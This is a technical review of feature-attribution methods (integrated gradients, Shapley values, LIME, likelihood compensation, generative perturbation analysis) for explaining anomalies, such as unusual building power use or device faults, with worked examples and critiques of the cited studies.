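Idé and Abe trained a model on real data to predict house prices in districts of Boston, then examined the two districts with the highest anomaly scores. In the second, the average number of rooms was close to that of the whole dataset. IG, with the mean as its baseline, gave the number of rooms a large score, but EIG and the Shapley value gave it a score of almost zero. They then recomputed the scores with ten random samples of 100 districts as background data, and the standard deviation of the score for rooms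 was larger than the score itself. They explain that when an input lies near the middle of the data, some baselines are above it and others below, so their contributions largely cancel. The district was anomalous because its price was far from the prediction, which had little to do with how far it was from an average district.

### Three outcomes, one set of scores

Idé and Abe illustrate the theorems with a model simple enough to work out by hand:

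f = 2 cos(πa) cos(πb)

The test point is a = ½, b = 0, where the prediction is 0. The example compares three observed outcomes, y = 1, y = 0 and y = −1, which deviate from the prediction by 1, 0 and −1. The outcome y = 0 is normal.

With baseline (0, 0), IG assigns the full −2 to a, because the prediction falls from 2 to 0 and b does not change.

With baseline (0, 1), both inputs change and the prediction rises from −2 to 0. The model can be rewritten as cos π(a + b) + cos π(a − b). Each term rises from −1 to 0 along the path, and IG splits each rise between a and b in proportion to how much they contribute to the change inside the brackets.

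- The sum a + b falls by ½, to which a contributes +½ and b contributes −1. The shares are therefore −1 for a and 2 for b.
- The difference a − b rises by 1½, to which a contributes ½ and b contributes 1. The shares are ⅓ for a and ⅔ for b.

Adding up gives −⅔ for a and 8/3 for b, which together make 2, as the sum rule requires.

For the Shapley value, Idé and Abe assume that both inputs are spread evenly between −m and m for a whole number m. The cosine waves then average to zero, so the value function is 0 when fewer than two inputs are present. When both are present, it equals the prediction. Each input therefore gets half the prediction, which is 0 at this test point.

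LIME returns the slopes, which are −2π for a and 0 for b.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| IG, baseline (0, 1) | −⅔ | 8/3 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 0 |
| LIME | −2π | 0 |

These are the scores for y = 1, and they are also the scores for y = 0 and y = −1.

According to Idé and Abe, an ideal method would give a strong score to a alone for the two anomalies and no score to either input in the normal case. Their own method does this, with opposite signs for the two anomalies. They reason that b cannot account for the deviations, because when a is ½, the model predicts 0 for every value of b. The prediction becomes 1 when a is changed to ⅓ and −1 when a is changed to ⅔. That makes a the natural candidate, but it does not prove that anything was wrong with a, since a faulty meter for y would have produced the same three observations.

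The standard methods also do better here than the word "agnostic" might suggest. LIME singles out a, as does IG with baseline (0, 0). Idé acknowledges in the slides that LIME and IG identify the right variable for both anomalies, and objects only that they cannot tell the anomalies apart. But IG identifies the right variable only with a suitable baseline. With baseline (0, 1), it ranks b first.

The normal case is perhaps less of a problem than it looks, because engineers usually run an anomaly detector first and would never ask for an explanation of an observation that matches the prediction. But detection does not help with the two anomalies, which get identical attribution scores even though too much power use and too little may have different causes.

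*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, the companion paper by Idé and Abe, gives the formula with sin(πb) as its second factor, which appears to be a misprint. The sine is zero at b = 0, so the model would predict 0 there for every value of a, and no change in a could explain either anomaly. The results the paper describes fit the cosine version.

### Where the theorems stop

The proofs are correct, but they require y to be a separate term. Idé and Abe justify the Shapley proof by noting that F is linear in y, which is not enough. An engineer might prefer the relative deviation, y/f(x) − 1, which measures the gap as a share of the prediction. It is also linear in y, but y multiplies a function of the inputs and so does not cancel. For f = 2a + b again, with test point (1, 4), baseline (1, 1) and y held at its observed value, IG gives b a score of −1 if y is 6 and −2 if y is 12. The scores now depend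 on y, but they all grow in proportion to it, so their ranking stays the same. Squaring the deviation also breaks the proofs.

The theorems also concern only the scores of the inputs. If y is treated as a variable too, IG gives it a score of −(y − y′). With f = 2a + b, y = 10 and a baseline at which everything is zero, the scores are 2 for a, 4 for b and −10 for y. They now add up to −4, the value of F. So IG does register the deviation, but it attributes any change in the outcome entirely to the outcome itself. An engineer investigating an unusual meter reading would learn only that the reading is high. LIME would be even less informative, since the slope of F with respect to y is −1 however large the deviation is.

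The Shapley proof also requires that the average prediction not depend on y. This holds for the marginal average, but averaging instead over past cases with the same outcome and the same present inputs makes the scores depend on y. The condition is easy to miss because Idé and Abe call their marginal averages conditional.

For example, suppose two 1-kilowatt heaters, a and b, are each on half the time, independently of each other. The meter reads correctly 80 per cent of the time, 1 kilowatt too high 10 per cent and 1 kilowatt too low 10 per cent. Heater a is now on and heater b is off, so the prediction is 1 kilowatt.

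| Averages used | Meter shows 1 | Meter shows 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.50, −0.50 |
| Conditional on the meter reading | 0.11, −0.11 | 0.04, −0.84 |

Each cell gives the score of a, then that of b. The marginal scores do not depend on the meter reading, as the theorem implies. The conditional scores change a good deal with it. When the meter shows 2, both heaters are usually on, and the average prediction over such cases is 1.8. The recorded state of b, "off", conflicts with this reading, and b gets a score of −0.84.

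This looks more like a diagnosis, but it is hard to do in practice. It requires paired records of past inputs and outcomes, which Idé and Abe assume the user does not have. Anomalies are also rare by definition, so there may be few or no past cases with a similar outcome to average over. Most people use the marginal average anyway, so the theorem covers most of what they compute.

The definition of "deviation-agnostic" changes y and keeps x fixed. This fits a building whose power use departs from the prediction while all the input readings are correct. A faulty input sensor instead changes x and leaves y as it was. With f = 2a + b, suppose the true inputs are (1, 4) and the outcome is a normal 6, but the sensor for b shows 9. The prediction becomes 11 and the deviation −5. From baseline (0, 0), IG gives (2, 9) instead of (2, 4), so the score of b rises by exactly the size of the deviation.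 IG still meets the formal definition because its scores don't depend on y, but they do respond to this fault, so "outcome-agnostic" might have been a better name.

Idé has continued to work with Shapley values. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, repeats the objection in a narrower form, saying that the Shapley value is insensitive to deviations "when the prediction function itself is used as the value function". The paper then adapts the Shapley value to search for the causes of defects in semiconductor wafers. Its data cover 572 wafers, about half of them defective, and 23,498 kinds of measurement, with 94 per cent of the values missing. A classifier estimates the probability that a wafer is defective. The method adds the measurements in the order of the wafer's path through the factory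 and credits each with the resulting change in that probability.

These scores are also differences between predictions, so they are the same whether or not the wafer turned out to be defective. This matters less than in the office building, because the building's model represents normal operation and never predicts an anomaly, while this classifier was trained on both good and defective wafers. When it predicts a defect, explaining the prediction can point to the measurements associated with defects. But the classifier missed 20 per cent of the defective wafers, and for those the scores explain why it predicted a good one.

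## The likelihood-based alternative

Idé and colleagues responded to this problem with likelihood compensation (LC), which holds the observed outcome y fixed and searches for the smallest correction to the inputs that would have made the model predict that outcome. The correction to each input is its attribution score.

On a graph of the prediction against one input, the deviation is the vertical gap between the observation and the curve, while LC measures the horizontal gap. Suppose the tool for the office building predicts 300 kilowatts at 25 degrees, and each extra degree adds 10 kilowatts. If the meter shows 340, the temperature gets a score of +4, because 340 kilowatts would have been normal at 29 degrees. If the meter shows 260, the score is −4. *Computing Input Responsibility Scores in Black-Box Anomaly Detection* (Idé, 2024) describes the score as the "work" needed to bring an observation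 back to normal.

### The objective and its penalties

With several inputs, the correction is a vector δ with one entry per input. LC chooses the δ that maximises ln p(y | x + δ) while keeping the corrected input x + δ close to x. Idé and colleagues assume that deviations follow a bell curve with variance σ², and they use two penalties to keep the correction small. LC then minimises

[y − f(x + δ)]² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) × Σδᵢ² + ν × Σ|δᵢ|

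The first term is the anomaly score at the corrected input, apart from a constant. It reaches zero when the corrected prediction equals y. The user sets the penalty strengths λ and ν. The squared penalty discourages large corrections and tends to spread them over several inputs. The absolute penalty sets weak corrections to exactly zero, which keeps the list of corrected inputs short.

Idé and colleagues combine the absolute and squared penalties because the absolute penalty alone is known to pick arbitrarily among correlated variables in ordinary regression. LC's objective contains no information about correlations, so in LC the problem arises when two inputs have equal slopes. The absolute penalty is then the same whether the correction is applied to one input or split between them. Adding the squared penalty breaks the tie in favour of an equal split.

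LC can also find a single correction for a group of observations, such as the 24 hours of a day, by averaging the first term over the group. In a linear model with constant σ², the result depends only on the average deviation. If readings were 50 kilowatts above the prediction all morning and 50 kilowatts below it for an equally long afternoon, the deviations would cancel out and every input would score zero.

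Idé and Abe point out that LC resembles adversarial training, where developers look for small input changes that make a model err. LC instead looks for changes that would make an anomalous observation normal, but it shares the risk that the changed input is unrealistic. The building tool codes the days of the week as separate yes-or-no inputs, so a correction can produce a day that is fully Thursday and also 40 per cent Saturday. Users can add a penalty for impossible inputs, but they have to know which ones those are.

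### How the search works

The first step is to estimate σ² from other observations, leaving out the test point:

σ²(x) = Σ kₙ × [yₙ − f(xₙ)]² / Σ kₙ

The weight kₙ is a constant k₀ plus a term that falls from 1 towards 0 as observation n gets further from x. For standardised data, Idé and Abe recommend a k₀ of about 5 or more. At k₀ = 5, the nearest observation has at most 1.2 times the weight of the furthest, so σ² hardly varies with x. If there are too few observations to estimate σ², the user has to set it from prior knowledge.

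Other anomalies in the same records inflate the estimate of σ. If deviations are typically 10 kilowatts but reach 50 in 5 per cent of the hours, the estimate rises from 10 to about 15 kilowatts.

LC also needs the slopes of the prediction, which it estimates by querying the model. It changes one input by a random step, divides the change in the prediction by the size of the step, and averages the result over 10 such steps. The 2021 version instead fitted a linear model to 1,000 random points. Both approaches work even for models built from decision trees. In several experiments, a typical step was one standard deviation of the input. Such wide steps help where the prediction is locally flat, because the exact slope there is zero and would keep the search from starting.

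The search starts near δ = 0 and repeats two operations. The first moves the correction in the direction that reduces the remaining deviation:

φ = (1 − κλ)δ + κ × [y − f(x + δ)]/σ² × slopes

The step size κ starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 2 per cent each round. The second operation, soft-thresholding, applies the absolute penalty. It moves every φᵢ towards zero by κν, stopping at zero. The result is the new δ.

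In the earlier example of f = 2a + b at (1, 4), an observed outcome of 10 gives a deviation of 4. With σ = 1, λ = 0 and ν = 0.5, the first operation gives (0.8, 0.4), and soft-thresholding subtracts 0.05 from each, leaving (0.75, 0.35). The corrected prediction is 7.85, which reduces the deviation to 2.15. In later rounds, the deviation becomes so small that the first operation adds less to b than soft-thresholding subtracts. The correction to b then shrinks back to zero, and the search settles at (1.875, 0).

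Idé and Abe explain that the search converges when either the deviation or the slopes reach zero. This is exact only when there are no penalties. Penalties make the search stop earlier, at the point where the increase in penalties would outweigh the benefit of reducing the deviation further.

LC needs only queries to the model, with no formula, training data or chosen baseline, so Idé and Abe could run it on the office building's tool. Each query must take little compute, however, because one update with 12 inputs and 10 steps for each takes 121 queries per test point. Idé and colleagues report that with 13 inputs, LC took several seconds per observation on a laptop, while their exact Shapley calculation took about an hour.

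### Scores in the cosine example

For the model f = 2 cos(πa) cos(πb) at a = ½, b = 0, where the standard methods cannot tell the outcomes 1, 0 and −1 apart, Idé and Abe derive the LC scores for negligible penalties. The correction to a has to satisfy 2 cos(π(½ + δ)) = y, which gives

δ = arccos(y/2)/π − ½

| Observed outcome | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
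| −1 | +1/6 | 0 |

The score of b is zero because any small move away from b = 0 weakens the effect of a, so a would need a larger correction.

The formula only works for outcomes between −2 and 2, the range of the model. If y is 3, the search moves a to 0, where the prediction peaks at 2, and stops there because the slope is zero. The score is −½, and it would also be −½ for an outcome of 30. So LC reflects the size of a deviation only when some nearby input could have produced the outcome. This limit matters in practice because some models, such as random forests, can never predict more than the highest outcome in their training data.

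### How a linear model shares out the deviation

For a linear model with slopes w, we can solve the problem by hand. The corrected prediction is f(x) + w·δ, where w·δ is the sum of each slope times its correction. With only the squared penalty, LC minimises

(r − w·δ)² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) × |δ|²

where r is the deviation and |δ|² is the sum of the squared corrections. Setting the derivative to zero gives λσ²δ = (r − w·δ)w, so δ must be a multiple of w. Substituting δ = cw and solving for c gives

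δ = r w / (|w|² + λσ²)

The scores are proportional to the deviation, so LC is not deviation-agnostic. The deviation sets their sign and overall size, but the ratio between any two scores is the ratio of their slopes, whatever the outcome. In a linear model, this version of LC therefore ranks the inputs exactly as LIME does. The rankings can differ only if the model is nonlinear or LC uses the absolute penalty.

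The formula also shows how λ affects what a score means. Idé and Abe stress that LC scores are actual shifts, meaning that an observation would have looked normal at x + δ. This is nearly true if λσ² is small compared with |w|². If the two are equal, the shift closes only half the gap between the prediction and y. In their experiments, Idé and colleagues adjusted λ to put the scores on about the same scale as LIME's, a criterion unrelated to whether the prediction reaches y.

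A more serious difficulty is that many corrections fit equally well. With f = 2a + b and a deviation of 4, we can add 2 to a, or 4 to b, or add 10 to a and subtract 16 from b. A single observation supplies a single equation, 2δₐ + δ_b = 4, and the penalties choose among its infinitely many solutions. With σ = 1, the choice looks like this:

| Penalties | Score of a | Score of b | Part of the deviation closed |
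|---|---|---|---|
| squared, close to zero | 1.60 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| squared, λ = 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 3.64 |
| absolute, ν = 0.5 | 1.88 | 0 | 3.75 |
| both at 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.27 | 3.36 |

The type of penalty determines whether b gets half of a's score or zero. Idé and colleagues call ν the most important setting and say that users must tune it by hand for their application. For the office building, they chose both penalty strengths to match the number and scale of non-zero scores that the domain experts preferred.

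The units of the inputs matter even more, although changing them alters neither the model nor the observation. Suppose b is a length in metres. If we record it in centimetres, its slope falls from 1 to 0.01. A correction of 4 metres then counts as 400 and is penalised heavily, so almost all of the correction goes to a. If we record b in kilometres, its slope is 1,000, the same 4 metres counts as 0.004, and almost all of the correction goes to b.

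Idé and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling every input to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This removes the dependence on units but makes the scores depend on which records the analyst uses for rescaling. If a and b both have a standard deviation of 1, their scores are 1.6 and 0.8, as before. If b has a standard deviation of 3, the scores become 0.62 and 0.92 standard deviations, and b ranks first. Temperature varies less within one October than over a year, so the same hour could get a different explanation depending on how many months of data the analyst includes.

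LC removes the baseline and, according to Idé's 2024 slides, eliminates the dependence on arbitrary reference points. But the scale of the inputs and the form of the penalty now affect the scores much as the baseline did, and they are harder for a reader of the scores to see.

### From one correction to a distribution

LC returns a single score per input, with no measure of its uncertainty. Idé and Abe introduced generative perturbation analysis (GPA) in the paper that proved the theorems on deviation-agnostic methods. GPA gives each score a probability distribution by treating δ as unknown and using Bayes' rule to infer it from the observation.

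The prior, which describes δ before anyone looks at the outcome, is a bell curve centred on zero, because zero correction represents the normal state. Idé and Abe later add an absolute penalty to it, as in LC. The likelihood describes how probable the outcome y is if the corrected prediction is f(x + δ). Here Idé and Abe treat the noise level as unknown and average over its possible values. This turns the bell curve into a t-distribution, which has heavier tails and so treats large deviations as less surprising. The most probable correction minimises

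(η/2) × Σδᵢ² + ην × Σ|δᵢ| + (a₀ + ½) × ln{1 + [y − f(x + δ)]²/(2b₀)}

where η sets the strength of the prior, and a₀ and b₀ set the shape and width of the t-distribution. The search works as in LC. The published algorithm, however, uses a threshold of ην, whereas minimising the stated objective requires κην. With the step size of 0.08 that Idé and Abe used on two datasets, following the printed version would make the absolute penalty 12.5 times too strong.

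Idé and Abe chose the heavy tails to make GPA robust to noise, but the tails can also give a large anomaly a smaller correction than a moderate one. In LC, the push towards a larger correction grows with the deviation. In GPA, it is proportional to r/(2b₀ + r²), which rises and then falls. For example, with a single input, a slope of 1, a σ of 1, and the settings from the paper's diabetes experiment without the absolute penalty, a deviation of 4 produces a correction of about 3.9. A deviation of 20 produces only about 1.6, because the model treats most of it as noise in y. For the same deviations, LC with a squared penalty of the same strength gives corrections of 2.9 and 14.3. An analyst who expects bigger anomalies to get bigger scores could therefore misread GPA.

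Idé and Abe get a distribution for each input's score by varying that input's correction while holding all the others at their most probable values. They then rescale the resulting probabilities to add up to one. This takes little computation, since about 100 points per input are enough.

But such a slice leaves out the uncertainty about how to share the correction among the inputs. For f = 2a + b with a deviation of 4, a bell-curve likelihood with σ = 1 and a prior strength of 0.1, we can calculate the distribution exactly. The most probable correction to a is 1.57. The slice has a standard deviation of 0.49, so the score appears to be well above zero. If b can vary too, the standard deviation is 1.47, and a score of zero is quite plausible. The slice is three times too narrow because it treats the correction to b as known.

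Idé and Abe compare GPA with BayLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME that reports uncertainty for each slope. They show that the variance of each slope is approximately 1/(α + βN), where N is the number of artificial points and α and β are settings for the prior and the noise. The variance is therefore about the same for an input that drives the prediction and for one that has no effect. In their experiment on Boston house prices, BayLIME's curves differed only in their centres, while GPA's also differed in shape.

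The BayLIME formula is an approximation that needs many artificial points. Idé and Abe used 10 for about a dozen inputs, which is too few. Even with the exact formula, any differences in spread would come from the random draw of the points, not from the model being explained.

GPA's spreads do depend on the model. In the linear case, the variance of a slice is 1/(wᵢ²/σ² + η), so a steeper slope gives a narrower curve. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.49 for a and 0.95 for b, and an input with no effect would have 3.16, the same as the prior. These spreads are more informative than BayLIME's constant spread, but they mainly measure how strongly the prediction responds to each input, and a narrow curve is not evidence that the input caused the anomaly.

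### A wrong outcome and the bell curve

LC holds y fixed, but y itself may be wrong. Idé and Abe reply that their framework treats y as noisy, so y need not be exactly right. They argue that if the error far exceeds the assumed noise, the problem is ill-posed for any attribution method.

The first part of the reply holds for small errors, but LC can attribute little of a deviation to noise. Suppose the true outcome in the linear example is a normal 6 and a faulty meter shows 10. With λ = 0.5 and σ = 1, LC attributes 0.36 of the deviation to noise and the other 3.64 to a and b, although both are correct. It would give the same scores if the true outcome were 10.

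One observation cannot show whether the meter or an input is at fault, just as it cannot show whether a or b is at fault. LC uses its penalties to settle the question for a and b. It could treat the meter the same way, by reporting the unexplained part of the deviation as a score for y and letting the user specify how much to trust the meter. GPA already comes close to this when it leaves most of a very large deviation unexplained.

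The other objection is that real data rarely follow a bell curve. Idé and Abe answer that only the deviations need to follow one, not the outcomes. They compare this with Gauss's work on astronomy, where the measurement errors followed a bell curve but the planetary motions did not.

The linear case largely supports the view that the likelihood's shape matters little. With a squared penalty, any smooth likelihood that depends only on the deviation gives corrections proportional to the slopes, so its shape cannot change their ranking. With negligible penalties, any likelihood that peaks at a deviation of zero gives the same correction sizes, because the best correction brings the prediction to y. The shape matters when the penalties are substantial and the deviation is large, and it accounts for the difference between LC's 14.3 and GPA's 1.6. The single peak in the office building's deviations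 doesn't favor a Gaussian over a t-distribution, because both have a single peak.

### Later work

IBM has turned LC into a commercial product, according to Idé and Abe. Idé (2023) also released reference code for GPA that includes LC and the standard methods, so users can run them all on the same data.

The 2024 slides present defect density on semiconductor wafers as a natural application, since engineers need to explain deviations from a complex model. However, the wafer method of Miyaguchi and colleagues builds on the Shapley value rather than LC. Idé and Miyaguchi (2025) then introduced another method for the same problem in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis*.

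*A Bayesian explanation of machine learning models based on modes and functional ANOVA* (2024) is an independent follow-up by Long, who works at Honeywell. Like LC, Long's method infers the inputs that best fit a given outcome, but it adds a prior based on how the inputs are distributed in the data. This prior favours realistic inputs, which LC's penalties do not, but requires the data. The paper inaccurately describes LC as a method that computes SHAP values for rare events.

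Long's scores also explain a different quantity, which is how far an outcome lies from a typical outcome. Any gap between the outcome and the prediction goes into an error term. In one test, the outcome was the sum of three inputs, each of which clustered around 0, 4 and 8. The lowest of 10,000 simulated outcomes was −6.2, and the most common outcome was around 15.7. Long's method found that the most probable inputs for 15.7 were about 8, 8 and 0. Measured from those values, the three inputs accounted for 48, 45 and 7 per cent of the difference between the two outcomes, while SHAP gave each about a third.

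Long considers the uneven split more intuitive, but that split depends on a fairly small difference in probability. Under the same distributions, inputs of about 8, 0 and 8 are roughly three quarters as probable as the selected combination, and choosing them would give the small share to the second input instead of the third.

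## The case for keeping the methods and using a normal state as baseline

LC does not use a baseline. Other researchers consider the baseline the most useful part of an attribution and blame the poor results on badly chosen baselines. They argue that IG and Shapley values can explain anomalies if the baseline represents normal operation.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a review of social-science research by Miller, who concluded that people explain an event relative to another event that did not happen. Every explanation answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?" On this view, the baseline is Q, so changing it changes the question and, with it, the scores. *The Explanation Game* (2019) therefore recommends that the person who wants the explanation choose the reference inputs deliberately instead of leaving them to the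 software. The climate study with three baselines, which first appeared as *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), treats the dependence on the baseline as an advantage for the same reason.

A technician diagnosing an anomaly wants to know why a device is behaving this way rather than normally, so normal behavior seems a fairly obvious point of comparison. The normal state used as the baseline should also resemble the anomaly as closely as possible, so that irrelevant differences such as the time of day do not dominate the scores.

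Using a normal state as the baseline is a good answer to the complaint that baselines are arbitrary. It may also answer the complaint that the methods ignore the deviation, depending on which output they explain.

### Sipple's method

Sipple (2020), in *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, applied this idea at Google to devices that heat, cool and ventilate offices. These devices have several normal modes, such as a comfort mode for occupied rooms and an eco mode for empty ones. Sipple wanted to compare an anomaly in eco mode with normal eco operation, not with the more distant comfort mode.

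The first step is to train a detector. Past records rarely have fault labels, so Sipple treats them all as normal and accepts that a few are not. He then generates artificial points by drawing each variable at random from a range slightly wider than the observed one. Most of these points are abnormal. If normal operation covered half the range of each of 10 variables, only 1 artificial point in 1,024 would fall inside it.

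A neural network learns to tell the real points from the artificial ones. Its output D(x) is close to 1 for normal points and close to 0 for anomalies. A perfectly trained network would output

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + k × u)

where p(x) is the density of the real data at x, u is the constant density of the artificial data, and k is the number of artificial points per real point. D therefore falls as x becomes less likely, which makes it an anomaly score turned upside down and squeezed between 0 and 1.

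The second step is to choose a baseline. Sipple takes the real points that the detector scores as almost certainly normal (at least 0.99 in one demonstration), normalises all the variables, and picks the point nearest to the anomaly in straight-line distance.

Finally, Sipple applies IG to D along the straight line from the anomaly x to this normal point u*. The path starts at the anomaly, so a positive score means that moving a variable back to its normal value makes the device look more normal. By the sum rule, the scores add up to D(u*) − D(x). This is about 1 for a clear anomaly, so each score can serve as a share of the blame. The technician also sees the values at u*, which indicate what each variable should have been. According to Sipple, blame on a single variable usually means a broken sensor, while blame on several variables helps identify a mechanical fault such as a stuck damper.

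Google piloted the system on more than 15,000 devices in 145 office buildings. Staff reviewed the anomalies daily, and over 44 per cent of them led to a call to technicians. That rate is encouraging for the detector, but it doesn't measure whether the explanations were correct.

### Why the theorems do not apply to this detector

Idé and Abe's proofs concern the function f(x) − y, in which the outcome y is a separate term that cancels. Sipple's detector has no separate outcome, and room temperature, which a regression model might predict, is one of the inputs, alongside the temperature setpoint. If the room gets too warm, D falls, and IG explains the abnormality itself by dividing that fall among the inputs.

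A normal baseline alone would not have achieved this. Suppose we explain the office building's predicted power use for 19 October, with an ordinary October Thursday as the baseline. The inputs are almost the same on both days, so the predictions are too. The IG scores therefore add up to about zero, however far the meter reading is from the prediction. To use Sipple's method, we would have to add the meter reading to the inputs and train a detector on past records, which Idé and Abe did not have.

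Sipple's scores also may not show the size or direction of a deviation. D cannot fall below 0, so if the detector is sure of the anomaly, the scores add up to about 1 whether a room is 5 or 15 degrees too warm. A room that is too cold can get the same positive scores. The technician has to read the size and direction from the observed and expected values, which may be enough for repair work.

### The attribution-error test

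Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, tested the method on two real faults. The first was a broken temperature sensor in a variable air volume (VAV) device, which controls airflow into a room. They had 406 anomalous observations of 12 variables for this fault. The second was the partial in-flight failure of a small aircraft's fuel pump, for which they had 448 observations of 16 variables.

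Expert technicians marked the variables relevant to diagnosing each fault, and each marked variable received an equal share of a total blame of 1. The attribution error is the absolute difference between a variable's score and its share, averaged over all variables. Sipple and Youssef kept the detector fixed and compared IG with SHAP and LIME. The last row of the table shows the error, calculated from their formula, of a method that gives every variable a score of zero.

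| Method | Aircraft error | VAV error |
|---|---|---|
| IG, nearest normal baseline | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| SHAP | 7.4% | 13.1% |
| LIME | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| All scores zero | 6.25% | 8.3% |

IG did significantly better than both comparison methods, but only slightly better than giving no explanation (a score of zero for every variable). The small margin is a weaker criticism than it seems, because a method whose scores are never negative and add up to 1 can match the all-zero error only by giving at least half of the blame to the marked variables. If IG's scores meet those conditions, it gave those variables at least 52 per cent of the blame for the aircraft and 55 per cent for the VAV device.

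LIME's scores cannot meet the same assumption, because the aircraft error could then be at most 12.5 per cent. Its slopes have no fixed total, so part of its error may only reflect a different scale. Sipple and Youssef suggest that LIME also does poorly because the detector's output is nearly flat around an anomaly, which makes the local slopes small and noisy. IG was designed to avoid this problem.

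The test has two larger weaknesses. Hundreds of observations of one broken sensor are closer to one case than to hundreds, so the significance tests overstate the evidence. Sipple and Youssef also compared IG with other methods, not with IG from a different baseline, so the results cannot show that using the nearest normal point caused the advantage. They also offer a proof that IG gives higher scores to variables with more influence on the detector, but they define influence by the IG formula, which makes the result true by definition.

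More recent work does not consistently favour IG. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) applied IG and SHAP to a network that recognises faults in a simulated chemical plant. The methods mostly highlighted the same variables but differed on four faults. For one of these, a random variation in the composition of a feed, IG highlighted the reactor's cooling system, while SHAP highlighted the compressor's work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water, which had departed further from normal. Gravanis and colleagues judged SHAP more informative, based on their knowledge of the process.

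### Matching the background to the anomaly

Shapley values can use the same idea with a set of similar cases instead of a single point. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, did this for a house, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office building. They trained ten types of neural network to forecast energy use from the previous 48 hours of 10 variables (480 inputs), and counted an hour as anomalous if the forecast error was unusually large. For each anomaly, they used the 100 most similar 48-hour windows from the training data as the background and compared the results with those from a random background.

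They measured similarity by weighted cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. The weights were meant to emphasise the inputs that mattered most for forecasting, but had little effect in practice. For the house, the weights started at 1 and peaked at 1.35 for recent energy use, while the weight for the hour of the day never exceeded 1.007.

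In one anomaly, the house used 4.75 units of energy when the network had forecast 1.60. SHAP gave the highest scores to calendar variables such as the month when the background was random, but to recent energy use and the weather when it was matched. This change is expected under the argument for similar baselines, because windows from the same season cannot differ much in the month.

Noorchenarboo and Grolinger ran LIME, a permutation method and three versions of SHAP on each of the five datasets. Matching reduced the variability of the scores in all 25 combinations of method and dataset, by between 4 and 80 per cent, with an average of 38 per cent. The reduction was statistically significant in 15 combinations. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger conclude that matched backgrounds make explanations more stable and reliable.

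That conclusion goes too far, because "variability" here means how much the scores differ between anomalies, and different anomalies may well need different explanations. The measure does not capture the problem that motivated the study, which is that repeated runs on the same anomaly can disagree. A matched background also makes the scores smaller, because it lies closer to the test point. Halving every score would count as a 50 per cent improvement, even though the ranking of the variables would stay the same. Dividing the variability by the average size of the scores would have shown how much of the improvement was real.

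The scores also remain deviation-agnostic, because SHAP explains the forecast. The deviation only determines how Noorchenarboo and Grolinger label the inputs. When actual use is above the forecast, they call inputs with negative scores "contributors" to the anomaly and inputs with positive scores "offsets". If the house had used 0.5 units instead of 4.75, the scores would have been the same but the labels would have swapped. The study had no records of faults to check the contributors against.

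### Anomalies in the background

Noorchenarboo and Grolinger selected similar windows from all the training data, without removing abnormal ones. Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) deliberately included anomalies in the background for *ShaTS*, which adapts Shapley values to time series from industrial sensors. They used 500 ten-second windows from a water-treatment test plant, of which 12.1 per cent were anomalous, to match the proportion in the full data.

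A network trained to recognise cyberattacks on the plant detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. ShaTS ranked the attacked sensor or actuator first in 14 of these, and KernelSHAP, a standard approximation to Shapley values, did so in 6. When the methods ranked the plant's six processes instead, ShaTS put the attacked process first in 19 cases and KernelSHAP in 8.

Both methods used the same background, so it cannot explain this difference. ShaTS treats all readings from one sensor as a single player, so it needed only 44 scores, one for each sensor or actuator. KernelSHAP had to estimate 690 scores and then add them up for each sensor. If the inputs did not interact, the two methods' totals would match when computed exactly. The gap must therefore come from interactions between readings or from errors in estimating so many scores.

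A small proportion of anomalies in a broad background may do little harm. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if sensor a or sensor b is out of range, and 0 otherwise. In the case to be explained, only a is out of range. With an entirely normal background, the Shapley values are 1 for a and 0 for b. If b is out of range in 12.1 per cent of the background rows, the values become 0.94 and −0.06. Sensor b now has a negative value because it is normal in this case, but a still ranks first by a wide margin.

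Anomalies in the background do much more harm when it contains only the nearest cases. The past records most similar to a fault may be earlier occurrences of the same fault. Because they share the faulty variable's abnormal value, that variable gets a score of zero. Sipple guards against this by accepting only points that the detector rates as normal. *A New Framework for Explainable Rare Cell Identification in Single-Cell Transcriptomics Data* (2026) builds each reference set from the ten most similar normal cells. But this protection depends on the detector, which will have learned to rate a stuck damper as normal if the damper was stuck for most of the training period.

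There is little direct evidence on how much a purely normal background helps in practice. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) tested SHAP with a background of only harmless network traffic. It measured how well the scores correlated with the effect of replacing important inputs with their averages. For a neural network, the correlation averaged 0.62 over four datasets, against 0.63 for the standard set-up. Some versions of SHAP in the study also corrected impossible input combinations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the background. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found mostly small differences between an all-zero and an average background, and only a marginal gain from random samples of the training data. It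 did not compare normal with abnormal backgrounds, and it calls the subject under-explored.

### Which normal state?

A device with several modes has several normal states, and the nearest one is not always the right baseline. Suppose an office sets its thermostat to 20 degrees at night and 24 during the day, and the room temperature normally matches the setpoint. One night the temperature sensor starts reading too high. The detector responds only to the gap between the setpoint and the reading.

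| Faulty reading at night | Nearest normal state | Blame on the reading | Blame on the setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | night (20, 20) | 100% | 0% |
| 24.5 | day (24, 24) | 11% | 89% |

When the reading is 23 degrees, the nearest normal state is the night state, and IG correctly attributes the anomaly to the reading. When the fault grows and the reading rises to 24.5 degrees, the day state is nearer. Reaching it means changing the setpoint by 4 degrees and the reading by only half a degree, so IG wrongly attributes the anomaly to the setpoint.

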